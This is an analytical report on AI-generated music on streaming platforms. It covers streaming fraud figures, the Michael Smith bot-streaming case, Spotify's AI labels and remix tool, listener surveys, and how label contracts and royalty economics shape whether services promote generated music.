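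AI tracks accounted for about 0.5% of Deezer's streams in November 2025, and up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent (Deezer, 2025). By April 2026 their share of streams had risen to between 1% and 3%, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). If 85% of these streams were fraudulent, real listening to AI music made up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. The true figure could be higher, because 85% is Deezer's upper estimate and dates from 2025.

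Most fraudulent streams on Deezer in 2025 went to tracks that its detector did not flag as AI-generated. Deezer judged that 8% of all streams that year were fraudulent. Even if AI tracks had 3% of streams and 85% of those were fake, the fake AI streams would make up about 2.6% of all streams, less than a third of the fraud.

Deezer says few people hear AI music on its service because it keeps detected tracks out of its recommendations and its editors' playlists. A listener is therefore likely to hear one only by searching for it, following a link or playing another user's playlist. The low share of streams was measured on a service that hides AI music, and a service that promoted it might get a very different result.

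In July 2026 Deezer went further and said it would remove AI tracks that uploaders had used for fraud or that nobody had played for six months.

### Michael Smith's bots

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran the best-documented fraud of this kind from about 2017 to 2024. According to the US Department of Justice indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people to open streaming accounts under invented names. He then used software on rented cloud computers to make these accounts play his songs all day.

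In October 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of what his bots could earn. He had 52 cloud accounts running 20 bots each, and each of the 1,040 bots could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 streams a day. He assumed an average royalty of half a cent per stream, which would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year.

At that rate each bot would earn about $95 a month. Smith usually put the bots on family plans, the cheapest way to buy several accounts at once. If a family plan cost $15 a month for six people, each bot cost him $2.50 a month.

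The other $92.50 came from other rights holders' shares of the pool, and prosecutors said the fraud diverted both recording and songwriting royalties this way.

The services may have made a little money from Smith. Between 2020 and 2023 he moved $1.3 million to a company that issued debit cards, and he used the cards to pay for the bots' subscriptions. If he spent all of it on subscriptions and the services kept 30%, they earned about $400,000.

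In October 2018, a distributor told Smith that several services had reported him and that it planned to remove his releases. In March 2019, a streaming service concluded that he had committed fraud. He denied the accusations and continued for about five more years.

Smith's main difficulty was a shortage of songs. A billion plays of one song would have attracted attention, so he needed to spread them over tens of thousands. In December 2018 he told two accomplices that they needed "a TON of songs fast" to get around the services' anti-fraud rules.

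Smith got the songs from the chief executive of an AI music company, who agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 a month. Smith paid $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The files arrived with random strings of letters and numbers for names, so he gave them titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such as Calm Baseball. The supplier called them "instant music" rather than music, but their quality hardly mattered because bots were streaming them.

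In February 2024 Smith boasted of 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or $0.003 per stream. His bots played the tracks 80.9 million times in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That averages about four times as many streams per day as he had planned in 2017.

Spotify's 1,000-stream threshold, which began in April 2024, makes Smith's method harder. Four billion streams over five years is 800 million a year. If he had spread them evenly over 300,000 songs and four services, each song would have had about 670 plays a year on Spotify, too few to earn recording royalties. To earn them, he would have had to play fewer songs more often, which would have made him easier to catch.

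Smith pleaded guilty, and on 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). The indictment put his takings at more than $10 million, but by sentencing the figure was more than $8 million.

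### AI acts with real audiences

Some AI acts have attracted human listeners. The Velvet Sundown, a 1970s-style rock band, appeared on Spotify in June 2025 and passed a million monthly listeners within weeks. Journalists could find no trace of its members, and in July its profile changed to describe the band as a synthetic music project under human creative direction.

A million monthly listeners can mean little listening, because Spotify counts anyone who has played a song at least once in the past 28 days. If each of them played one track once, the uploader would earn about $3,000. Some of the listeners probably came because of the news coverage.

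Sienna Rose, a soul singer with no record of live performances, had songs on Spotify's viral chart in January 2026. Selena Gomez used one of them in an Instagram post. Deezer told the BBC that its detector had flagged many of the singer's tracks as AI-generated. This case is better evidence than The Velvet Sundown's that listeners accept AI music, because many people seem to have liked the songs before reading anything about their origin.

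There is no public evidence that Spotify commissioned either act or paid a lower rate for its music.

### Spotify's labels and removals

On 11 August 2026 Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for artists whose public identity seems to be AI-generated and who do not represent a real person. The badge has been appearing since mid-September on artist profiles, in search results and beside tracks in playlists. Artists can declare themselves AI personas, but Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to label AI artists with new ‘AI Persona’ badge* reported that human reviewers and "AI investigative tools" would also apply the badge. Spotify began with profiles above a certain audience size, and artists can appeal.

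Spotify by default leaves acts with the AI Persona badge out of its editors' playlists and personalised recommendations, although it can still recommend their music to people who follow them.

Spotify says the badge concerns an artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Its reviewers look for photorealistic AI-generated people, so someone who uploads AI-generated piano music under an invented name with a picture of a lake would probably not get the badge. A human composer who used an AI-generated portrait for a pseudonym might get one. Most of the ghost artists in Spotify's mood playlists would presumably not get one, since people played their music and many of their profiles don't show a face.

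Spotify's AI Credits give information about the music itself, but they depend on disclosure. Spotify says it receives tens of thousands of these credits a day, but a single track can carry several, and the total doesn't show how many AI tracks go undeclared.

Spotify also announced in September 2025 that it had removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in the previous 12 months. Some press accounts reported these as 75 million AI tracks. The law firm Venable (2026) describes them as spam tracks, which is closer to what Spotify said. Spotify's examples of spam included mass uploads, duplicates and artificially short tracks, all of which people used before music generators became popular.

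Deezer's figures also make it implausible that most of the tracks Spotify removed were AI-generated. Over roughly the same 12 months, Deezer received 10,000 to 30,000 AI tracks a day, or fewer than 10 million in total. Uploaders usually send the same files to many services, so Spotify probably received a similar number. If so, AI tracks from that year could explain only about an eighth of the removals, and Spotify must also have deleted many other tracks, some perhaps years old.

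### Can listeners tell the difference?

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks, two of them AI-generated, to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked which were fully AI-generated. Deezer, which commissioned the test, announced that 97% of people had failed, and news outlets turned this into headlines claiming that 97% of people cannot tell AI music from human music.

Deezer did not define failure, but it presumably meant getting at least one track wrong. Someone guessing at random on three yes-or-no questions would get all three right 12.5% of the time, but only 3% of the participants did. Either many of them chose an answer such as "don't know", or the tracks were misleading, for example because the AI songs sounded more like people's idea of a human recording than the real song did.

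Ipsos played only three tracks, so the result depends heavily on which ones it chose. It does show that some AI songs can pass as human-made with nearly everyone, which is enough for a supplier of background music.

Listeners may still change their minds about music once they know AI made it. Daniel Shank and colleagues tested this in three studies published in 2023. In the first, people rated excerpts of electronic and classical music and said whether they thought a person or an AI had composed them. They gave lower ratings to the pieces they attributed to AI, though they may have attributed pieces to AI because they already disliked them.

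The other two studies dealt with that problem by telling people who the composer was. This made no difference to ratings of electronic music, but people liked classical pieces less when told that an AI had written them.

Shank and colleagues suspected that the AI label didn't make listeners like electronic music less because the music already sounded artificial. If so, labels would do more to protect singers and pianists than producers of electronic study music. But people who rate an excerpt lower in an experiment may not cancel a subscription, and neither this work nor the Ipsos test measured what people would pay.

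### What people say and what they play

In a second Ipsos survey, reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 80% of 9,000 people agreed that services should clearly label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Of those who use streaming services, 72% wanted to know when their service recommended fully AI-generated music.

The share of streaming users who would like to filter out fully AI-generated music fell from 45% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. In 2025, 40% said they would skip a fully AI-generated track without listening, while 66% said they would listen to AI music at least once out of curiosity. These shares total more than 100%, so some people must have given both answers.

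That curiosity is fading. In 2026, the share willing to try AI music once was down to 61%. In the United States, the share who saw AI as a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 percentage points in a year, to 37%. The music data company Luminate also found that interest fell between May and November 2025, and attributed the drop to people whose view had turned from positive to negative, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). About a third of Luminate's respondents were indifferent.

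People's objections depend on how much of the work AI does. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 45% found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, and 54% found it unacceptable for that artist to make a whole track with little human involvement.

Deezer also found that, of the more than 53,000 people who joined it from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, however, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none.

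The two figures come from different groups of people, so Deezer's comparison is less exact than its press release suggests. If the groups were alike, though, at least 31% of people would be wrong about their own playlists, because 57% and 74% add up to 131%.

Detector errors can't explain much of the 57%. At the highest error rate Deezer admits, someone with 1,000 human-made songs would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one wrongly flagged. But the 57% includes anyone with at least one AI track, so a person with 999 human recordings and one generated song counts as much as someone who listens only to generated music.

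The finding still matters for platforms, because these people had kept the tracks on services that mostly didn't label them. They may not have known the tracks were AI-generated, or they may have known and not minded. Deezer plans to add a switch before the end of 2026 that removes fully AI-generated music from search results, and the share of listeners who use it will be better evidence than any survey. That share will probably be well below 41%, since many people never change their settings, so a low figure wouldn't prove that listeners are happy with AI music.

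### Who gains when people play these tracks?

Outside uploaders normally earn the full royalty rate, so the money for their AI tracks comes from other rights holders and the service saves nothing. If AI music's share of real listening were as low on Spotify as on Deezer, uploaders of AI music would have received between $17 million and $50 million of the $11 billion Spotify paid out in 2025. The true share may be larger, because Spotify did not start keeping AI Personas out of its recommendations until 2026.

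The large number of AI-generated uploads is therefore not evidence that platforms are replacing musicians. Deezer, Tidal and YouTube have been working against these uploads. This costs them little because they weren't making money from the tracks.

That would change if the uploaders accepted less than the normal rate. Someone who can make a track for a dollar has little reason to refuse the 30% royalty cut that Discovery Mode takes in return for promotion, and Spotify would then save money on AI tracks it had neither made nor commissioned. There is no public evidence of how many AI tracks, if any, are in the program. Spotify excludes acts with the AI Persona badge from recommendations by default, but it may not exclude generated music released under a name without a human face.

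## What changes when a streaming service owns the generator?

A streaming service that generated its own AI tracks could keep the royalties that now go to outside uploaders. No large service is known to do this at scale, but Spotify plans to release a generator in early 2027 that will let subscribers make covers and remixes of existing songs. The company says it will pay royalties when people play these tracks.

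### Uploading, buying or generating

Suppose a sleep playlist needs another hour of quiet piano. An outsider can generate it with a tool such as Suno, upload it through a distributor and hope that Spotify's software or editors pick it up. Spotify then pays the ordinary rate for each play. The uploader can see how their own tracks performed, but Spotify also knows what each listener played before and after them.

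Spotify can license music from a supplier that accepts a lower royalty rate, as it reportedly does through its Perfect Fit Content (PFC) program. The supplier decides what to record and can usually offer the same tracks to Apple Music.

A service with its own generator needs neither of them. Its staff or software describes the music needed, tests the results and puts the best ones in the playlist.

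| Arrangement | Who gets the royalties | Who chooses what people hear | Who holds the listening data |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider uploads AI tracks | The uploader, at the normal rate | The service, or listeners who search for the track | The service; the uploader sees only their own results |
| The service buys cheap tracks | The supplier, at a reduced rate | The service, from what the supplier offers | The service; the supplier sees only its own results |
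| The service generates the tracks | Nobody, or the owners of the music the generator learned from | The service, which also decides what exists | The service alone |

In the earlier example, the service gets 70% of the possible saving by buying tracks cheaply, without owning the generator. Moving a tenth of streams to bought tracks raises what it keeps from €30 to €34.90, compared with €37 if it owns and counts the tracks.

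A generator may also bring licensing costs, since Spotify would have to pay the owners of the recordings used to train it (Complete Music Update, 2026). If those owners demanded half the normal royalty on each generated stream, the service would keep only €33.50, less than it makes by buying from the cheap supplier. A generator therefore costs less than the supplier only if licences and computing together come to less than 30% of the normal rate.

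At its Investor Day in May 2026, Spotify set a gross margin target of 35% to 40% for 2030, up from 33% now. With royalties at 60% of revenue, it would reach 35% if 3.3% of its streams moved to music that it owned and counted when dividing royalties, and 40% if about 12% did. That doesn't mean Spotify plans to raise its margin this way. According to the Spotify (2026) summary, music accounted for only about a third of the margin's growth since 2022, with podcasts and audiobooks providing the rest.

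### What the listening data is good for

Spotify told investors that it collects 3.4 trillion "taste signals" a day. It had 761 million users at the time, so that is about 4,500 signals per user per day. The count must include nearly everything the app records, which makes it a poor measure of how much Spotify knows.

Spotify plans to release its remix tool first to some users as a research preview. Fans of an artist will make remixes and say which of two they prefer. Co-chief executive Gustav Söderström said these choices would train the model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify says it doesn’t need deals with all the majors* (2026). He regards Spotify's 777 million users as its advantage over other developers of AI music.

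A common way to use such choices is to give each remix a score and assume that

chance that a listener prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If tracks A and B have equal scores, the chance that a listener prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point more, the chance is 73%, and with two points more it is 88%. The software adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, then adjusts the generator to produce more music with high scores. Spotify's method may differ in its details, but any method of this kind needs many people to compare many tracks, and a company with a popular app can get those comparisons almost free.

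In principle, a service could do the same with ordinary listening by treating a track someone plays to the end as preferred to one they skip. This would work badly for sleep music, because people who are asleep don't skip tracks. It would work better for study or workout playlists.

Söderström told analysts in February that Spotify was building a dataset that links words to music, so that it could tell what "workout music" means to an American, a European or a Scandinavian. The trade publication Complete Music Update argued that a service can use this knowledge either to find a track or to generate one, and described the dataset as the one Spotify would need to replace the music industry's product. It also noted that Spotify cut off outside developers' access to its recommendation and audio analysis data in November 2024, which many people took as an attempt to keep that data from AI companies.

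A streaming service that knows exactly what a listener wants still needs recordings to train a model that can make it. Labels have licensed their music to Spotify for covers and remixes. Whether Spotify may also use the resulting model to make new music for its own playlists matters more than the size of its dataset, but that depends on contracts that outsiders haven't seen.

Spotify told investors it would soon make it easier to create "Personal Podcasts", short private recordings of generated speech made for one listener, such as a daily briefing. When a subscriber plays one instead of music, Spotify's royalty bill probably won't change much, as with its other podcasts. When a subscriber plays one instead of an audiobook, Spotify saves money, because it generally pays for audiobooks by listening time. So the first people to lose royalties to a generator that Spotify owns could be authors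 and narrators rather than musicians.

### Why a service might fight other people's AI tracks and promote its own

Ownership is most likely to cause trouble in placement, because a platform may favour its own products over those of others who sell through it, a practice called self-preferencing. Amazon is the usual comparison, because it sells its own goods beside those of outside sellers and can see what all of them sell. In 2020 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition rules, objected that Amazon was feeding outside sellers' confidential data into the systems that guide its own retail business. Amazon disputed this, but in 2022 it made a binding promise not to use the data.

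A streaming service can see which of its suppliers' recordings people play. It can't legally copy a popular recording, but copyright doesn't protect a genre, so if the service sees that people want eight hours of soft piano with rain, it can make its own.

A simple model shows how owning the tracks can change a service's attitude to AI music. Suppose a service has revenue of €100, keeps €30 and pays €70 to 1,000 equally popular musicians, each of whom needs €0.07 to carry on. AI tracks take some of the streams but attract no subscribers. Musicians who earn too little quit, and then listeners have less to choose from and some of them leave:

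revenue = 100 × (number of musicians / 1,000)^*b*

The number *b* measures how much subscribers care about having many musicians. If *b* is 0.5, losing 1% of the musicians costs the service about 0.5% of its revenue.

If outsiders upload the AI tracks, the service keeps 30% of revenue no matter who gets the streams. The tracks can only drive musicians away and shrink that revenue, so the service would prefer to have none.

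If the service owns the tracks and counts their streams, it keeps the 30% plus whatever royalties those streams would have earned. It then does best with the following amounts of its own music, assuming that generating a track costs nothing:

| *b* | Share of streams that are the service's own tracks | Revenue | What the service keeps | Musicians left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 71% | €73 | €58.50 | 209 |
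| 0.5 | 29% | €71 | €35.70 | 510 |
| 0.7 or more | None | €100 | €30 | 1,000 |

The service no longer has an incentive to use its own generated music once *b* reaches 0.7, which equals the royalty pool's share of revenue. The higher that share, the more damage to its catalogue a service would accept to avoid paying royalties.

These results are too extreme to be forecasts. Musicians also earn from concerts and other services, so few would quit because of what one company did. A handful of stars also matter far more to subscribers than thousands of other acts, and some generated music might attract subscribers too. But the model explains why the same company might remove AI uploads and build a generator, which would otherwise look inconsistent. Deezer, Tidal and YouTube have all acted against outsiders' AI tracks, but they may have been responding to the labels or to their listeners, so their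 actions don't prove that they follow the model's reasoning.

### Spotify's covers and remixes tool

On 21 May 2026 Spotify and Universal Music announced licences, covering both recordings and songs, that let Spotify build its remix tool. Claims Journal's *Spotify Strikes Deal With Universal Music* (2026) reported that the tool would be the first to let users make AI content on Spotify, and that Spotify's shares rose by about 16%. The remix tool may have contributed to the rise, but Spotify also announced its new margin target that day.

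Spotify then signed three more licences. The first, with Merlin in August, covers independent labels that Merlin says represent 15% of the world's recorded music market. Nine days later Spotify signed Kobalt, a music publisher, which added rights to songs but not to recordings. Believe and its distribution service TuneCore joined in October. Sony and Warner were still negotiating at the end of that month, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). Söderström has said that Spotify can launch without all the major labels, just as it once launched without the Beatles.

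A subscriber who pays for the tool will be able to turn a folk song into a dance track, for example, or hear it as if a different artist were singing it. Each remix will link back to the original. The Financial Times' sources said people would be able to add remixes to playlists, and plays would count towards the original song's chart position. The tool may add $4 to $5 a month to the normal subscription price. Early 2025 reports mentioned up to $5.99 for a wider package of fan extras that included a remix tool, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify and Universal Music Group strike landmark deal* (2026).

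Only Spotify users who pay extra can make remixes, but all users will be able to play them at no extra charge, according to WNYC's *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?* The remixes will therefore compete for the listening time of nearly 800 million people.

An artist must agree to take part in Spotify's AI remix tool even if their label has signed on. Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) describes two decisions for Believe's artists. They first choose whether to hear about AI programs, and those who say yes can then accept or refuse Spotify's.

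So far, not enough artists have agreed to take part in Spotify's AI remix tool. Spotify's finance chief, Christian Luiga, told a Morgan Stanley conference in November that the product was ready but that launching it with too few artists would make no sense (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Spotify-CFO deutet Problem bei KI-Remix-Tool an*). He wouldn't give a number and referred the question to the labels. Universal is trying to persuade its artists. One of the Financial Times' sources said that current stars had been harder to sign than some veterans.

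Spotify's sales pitch may explain the difference. Söderström told investors in September that an act from the 1980s or 1990s once had to hope another artist would cover its song, but could now hope all its fans would. Remixes could win back plays for a veteran whose fans have moved on to other music. A current star's fans already play the star's songs, so their remixes might mostly replace those plays, and the star would risk their voice and reputation for little extra money.

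### Whose streams would the remixes take?

In February, Complete Music Update asked whether remixes would share the royalty pool with everything else and, if so, whether Spotify's margin on them would be higher. Luiga has since answered the first question. Schwarzkopp reported that remixes will earn money from the pool like any other song and that Spotify will charge extra for the feature.

Suppose a service has a royalty pool of €70 and 10,000 streams, of which 4,000 go to artists who have opted in and 6,000 to other artists. Fans then make remixes that get 500 plays, and the royalties from those plays go to the artists behind the original songs.

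| What the 500 remix plays replace | Artists who opted in | Other artists | The service keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remixes yet | €28 | €42 | €30 |
| Plays of the original songs | €28 | €42 | €30 |
| Nothing, because people listen more | €30 | €40 | €30 |
| Plays of other artists | €31.50 | €38.50 | €30 |

Söderström's statement that a fan's remix "actually increases the share of the streaming pool that you get" is true in the last two rows, but everybody else then gets a smaller share. Spotify promised income "on top of what they already earn" to the artists and songwriters who take part.

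The tool's subscription does bring in new money. If 1% of Spotify's 306 million paying subscribers bought it at $4.50 a month, it would make about $165 million a year. Luiga said that Spotify wanted to charge for it in a way that preserved the margin for both sides. If that means rights holders get their usual two-thirds, they would receive $110 million, or 1% of what Spotify paid the music industry in 2025. The estimate is probably high, because subscribers in poorer countries would pay less. None of the parties has disclosed the actual split.

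If remixes took 1% of all streams away from artists who stay out, those artists would lose about $110 million a year, as much as the tool had brought in for the artists who joined. An artist who dislikes the tool may therefore join to limit the damage, much as labels may feel pressure to accept the royalty cut in Discovery Mode once their competitors have done so.

People who make covers for a living may have the most to lose. When a singer records an acoustic version of someone else's hit, a thousand plays at $0.003 each would bring about $2.40 for the singer's recording and $0.60 for the song. Spotify would pay the same $3 for an AI-made acoustic version, but under the reported plan the royalties would go to the artists behind the original. If people played that version instead, the cover singer would lose the $2.40.

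On these terms, Spotify would earn more from the extra subscription, while the remixes would mostly move royalties from some musicians to others, so it isn't replacing royalty-bearing music with something cheaper. It would have a reason to push remixes into people's playlists if they came with a royalty discount like the one in Discovery Mode. Nothing public rules out such a discount, since Luiga's conference remark isn't contractually binding.

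Spotify already treats other people's AI music more strictly than its own. Acts with the AI Persona badge don't appear in its recommendations by default, and Hypebot reported in an October headline that Spotify had excluded 50 million "AI slop" tracks from them. Kołodziej (2026), in *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion*, asked whether Spotify was making money from one kind of AI distortion while guarding against another. Söderström answers that the remixes involve real artists who have agreed to them. That distinction is fair, but it also favours the product Spotify sells.

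### Generators that want an audience

The companies that already make popular generators, by contrast, have the technology but need licences and listeners. Universal settled its dispute with the generator Udio in October 2025 on terms that stop users from downloading the songs they make or releasing them elsewhere, an arrangement known as a walled garden. Warner Music then settled with Udio on similar terms. But Warner's separate deal with Suno let users keep downloading their songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify eyes AI ‘derivatives’ as new revenue stream for artists* (2026).

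Whether users can take songs off the service where they made them affects streaming royalties. If someone makes a song on Udio and plays it there, Universal's share of Spotify's streams changes only if that person listens to Spotify less. If they make it on Suno, download it and release it through a distributor, it can take streams from Universal's artists on every service. Universal's Michael Nash warned that people could use artists' music to "compete with the artist on other platforms". Suno's Paul Sinclair defends Suno's approach as "open studios, not walled gardens". Warner accepted the risk, presumably because it thought Suno's payments would be worth more.

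Spotify's tool would also be a walled garden, but with far more users. Söderström has argued that artists should want fans to make remixes on Spotify because the fans and the largest royalty pool are already there.

A generator that keeps its songs in a walled garden also has a reason to become a streaming service, since users have to come back to hear them. In February an analyst asked Spotify whether Suno, Udio and others might do this and take some of its business. Co-chief executive Alex Norström replied that no rights holder was against Spotify's vision. That didn't answer the question, and Complete Music Update was scathing about his reply.

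A service that offered only generated music could avoid the royalty pool and pay whatever its licences required. But it would lack the songs people already know, and would struggle to keep a customer who also wanted to hear Taylor Swift. Spotify has those songs and the customers, but needs permission to generate music. Spotify and a generator company could each get what they lack through a partnership or by one buying the other, and Complete Music Update raised the possibility that Spotify would buy a generator company.

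The labels are selling to both streaming services and AI audio companies. Merlin lists Spotify among its partners, along with the AI audio companies Udio and ElevenLabs. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told investors in February that the more expensive subscriptions streaming services hope to sell to devoted fans would all include AI music-making tools, and that Warner was discussing this with the services.

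Amazon and Google each own a streaming service and have much larger businesses to support it. In 2025 Amazon announced that its voice assistant, Alexa+, would make songs on request using Suno, so Amazon had distribution but relied on another company's generator, at least for that feature. Google has developed its own Lyria music generators since 2023 and also owns YouTube. It therefore has the generator, the listeners and the listening data, which is closer to full ownership than anything Spotify has announced.

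YouTube decided this month to stop paying pooled subscription money for fully AI-generated music. If Google ever put tracks from its Lyria generator in YouTube's playlists, the policy would cost it little, since it would only be withholding money from itself. Google would save money only if those plays still counted towards the total used to divide the pool, which YouTube has not made clear.

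## What holds platforms back from replacing human music?

There is no public sign that Google has filled YouTube's playlists with music from its own generator. Record companies are probably the main deterrent for a service that has its own generator, because they can withdraw their catalogues and write contracts that cancel the saving on royalties. The risk of boring users is a weaker deterrent. The law mostly requires disclosure, and much of it doesn't apply to streaming.

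### What the labels' contracts can prevent

Universal, Sony, Warner and Merlin supplied about 72% of the label-delivered audio that people streamed on Spotify in 2025, according to Spotify's *Form 20-F*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. Each major label has a sister company that publishes songs. Several publishers often own parts of the same song, so losing one big publisher would force Spotify to take down many hits that other labels recorded.

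The 2016 Web IV ruling quoted a contract that limited how far a service could promote rival labels. Such terms are still in use, since Spotify tells investors that some of its licences contain anti-steering and non-discrimination clauses. Some licences also require the label's consent before Spotify starts certain new businesses. A label could presumably use such a clause to stop Spotify from launching a generator that makes music for its own playlists.

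The "most favored nation" clauses don't stop platforms from using cheap stock music, because a supplier that accepts a worse deal doesn't trigger them. They matter more when one label wins a new protection that others can claim.

Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, told staff in January 2026 that the company's agreements with streaming services keep "AI slop" out of the royalty pools that pay its artists, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI music superfans in 2026 memo*. Suppose a service has revenue of 100 and a royalty pool of 70, Universal has 30% of streams, and AI tracks then take a tenth of all streams, evenly from everyone. Without such an agreement, Universal's payment would drop from 21 to 18.90. With it, Universal would have 27 of the 90 streams that count, which is still 30%, and would still get 21.

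The service has to cover the missing 2.10, and if it keeps paying AI uploaders at the normal rate, the money comes out of its own 30. A clause like this gives a service a reason to stop paying for AI uploads or to remove them, which may help explain why several services have done so. If the service owned the AI tracks, the clause would cut its gain from 7 to 4.90, and if every label had the same clause, the gain would be zero.

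This makes the exclusion clause the strongest restraint on generated music, provided it works as Grainge described. Universal hasn't published the wording, and the clause's effect depends heavily on what counts as slop. A clause about AI also doesn't restrict Perfect Fit Content (PFC) recorded by human musicians.

Universal signed new agreements with Amazon in December 2024, Spotify in January 2025 and YouTube in October 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has struck a new YouTube deal that includes 'guardrails' around AI* reported that Grainge said the YouTube deal included "guardrails" on generative AI. On 4 December 2026 YouTube announced that it would stop sharing pooled subscription money with fully AI-generated music. The deal and the announcement may be connected, though YouTube presented the change as its own policy.

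Minimum guarantees set a floor on what a service owes a label. If a label expects €20 million from a service and has a guarantee of €18 million, steering listeners away from the label's music can save the service at most €2 million. Once the payment falls to the guaranteed amount, further steering saves nothing until the contract ends, usually after one to three years.

Spotify's guaranteed minimum payments look low. Its commitments under content licences came to €2.7 billion at the end of 2025, a little over a quarter of what it paid the music industry that year. Some of that money may be for podcasts or audiobooks, and some falls due in later years. Individual labels may have tighter guarantees, but overall Spotify could move a lot of listening to synthetic music before the guarantees stopped it.

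### Universal's withdrawal from TikTok

Universal carried out a label's strongest threat in 2024, withdrawing its music from TikTok when their licence expired on 31 January. One of its complaints was that the existing deal gave the big labels no share of TikTok's revenue, although TikTok's advertising income had grown about tenfold since 2021, to roughly $20 billion a year (Meyer, 2024, *Universal's fury will have a major impact on TikTok*). Universal also said TikTok was offering less than before and had tried to intimidate it by removing the music of some developing artists while keeping that of its stars.

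Universal accused TikTok of letting AI-generated recordings flood the app, building tools to make more of them, and demanding a contractual right that would let these recordings dilute the royalty pool. Universal called this "sponsoring artist replacement by AI". TikTok replied that Universal was putting greed ahead of its artists and telling a false story, but didn't say which part was false. A source at TikTok told the news agency AFP that Universal wanted terms like Spotify's, even though TikTok videos use at most 60 seconds of a song.

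Only Universal has described the clause that TikTok wanted, so the accusation is hard to judge. However, Reuters' *Universal Music Group artists to return to TikTok after new licensing pact* reported that AI remained a major point of contention when talks resumed in the spring.

Tatiana Cirisano, an analyst at MIDiA Research, called Universal's withdrawal of its music from TikTok the "nuclear option" in Michigan Public's *Taylor Swift, Drake, BTS and more may have their music taken off* (2024). The withdrawal expanded at the end of February, when TikTok also had to remove songs by Universal's songwriters. Those takedowns affected almost every record label, according to Radio X's *Universal Music Publishing Group focuses on TikTok's harmful approach to AI* (2024), and TikTok complained that Universal was hurting artists who had never signed with it.

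Universal's side was less united. Taylor Swift owns the copyrights in her recordings and let some of them return to TikTok while promoting an album. Reuters wrote that this might have weakened Universal's position.

Universal and TikTok settled on 2 May 2024. TikTok promised better pay for Universal's artists and songwriters, and said it would work with Universal to remove unauthorised AI-generated music and credit musicians more accurately (TikTok, 2024). The companies renewed the agreement in May 2026 and extended its AI protections (Universal Music Group and TikTok, 2026).

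The promise covers only "unauthorised" music. That plainly includes a fake Drake song, but an original piano piece from a generator may not need Universal's permission, so the public terms don't show whether such a piece can dilute the royalty pool. The companies also promised that the economics of the platform would flow to artists and songwriters, which could mean almost nothing or could mean that a clause excludes such pieces from the pool.

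Universal would find it much harder to leave Spotify than it did to leave TikTok. TikTok brought in about 1% of its revenue, so three months away cost it roughly €30 million. Wolters Kluwer's *Music streaming debates series part 2* puts Universal's market share at 31.5% or more. If its share on Spotify is the same, it received about €3 billion of Spotify's 2025 payouts, a quarter of Universal's revenue, and three months away would cost it nearly €800 million. Spotify would lose subscribers too, so each side has good reason to settle. Universal can credibly threaten to leave over its own royalty rate, but much less credibly over who recorded the music on a sleep playlist.

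### Does AI content hurt the platform itself?

A music service might still hold back from replacing human music, because a catalogue full of generated tracks could bore its users. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) models a platform where each creator can either make something by hand, at a cost, or take a random item from a generator for free. The platform can't tell handmade items from generated ones. It earns money when users like what they find, and gives creators a share.

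In each niche, the number of likes depends on how many listeners and how many items there are:

likes = listeners^*α* × items^(1−*α*)

In the worked examples, *α* is one-half, so the likes in each niche equal the square root of the product of its listeners and tracks. Suppose 50 listeners want cheerful music and 50 want sad music, and there are 100 tracks. If the tracks split evenly, each niche produces 50 likes, for a total of 100. If everyone uses a generator whose output is 90% cheerful, the cheerful niche produces 67 likes and the sad one 22, for a total of 89. Sad tracks are then scarce and each earns more, so some creators go back to writing them by hand, which raises the total to 92.

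The platform can encourage sad songs by paying a fixed bonus for any track that earns more than a set amount. Most of the bonus money goes to sad songs because they are scarce. The platform doesn't need an AI detector to run this scheme, and a generated sad song that earns enough also gets the bonus.

The table applies Chaimanowong's formulas to three generators. The platform keeps 85% of the revenue, so if tracks matched tastes perfectly, it would earn 85 out of 100.

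| Cheerful share of the generator's output | Likes without a bonus | Platform's profit without a bonus | Profit with the best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95 | 80.6 | No bonus pays off |
| 85% | 93 | 78.7 | 80.0 |
| 90% | 92 | 78.3 | 80.2 |

The bonus raises profit by about 2% when the generator is poor. When the generator is slightly better, the platform does best by paying nothing and letting everyone use AI. Generators keep improving, so this restraint weakens with time.

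The 85% revenue share matters even more. The platform pays the whole bonus but receives only its share of the extra revenue, so in this example a bonus can raise profit only if the platform keeps more than half. Chaimanowong gives 30% to 45% as typical for companies such as YouTube and Meta, and a music service keeps about 30%. At 30%, AI still lowers engagement, but paying creators to fix the problem would cost the platform more than it gained.

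A ten-round simulation provides a better case for paying. In each round, the generator learned from the previous round's tracks, including the generated ones. Without a bonus, its output drifted towards a middle ground that few listeners wanted. The best of the three bonuses tested raised profit over the ten rounds by about 8%. However, the platform kept 90% of the revenue in the simulation, and a real company could train its generator on older recordings.

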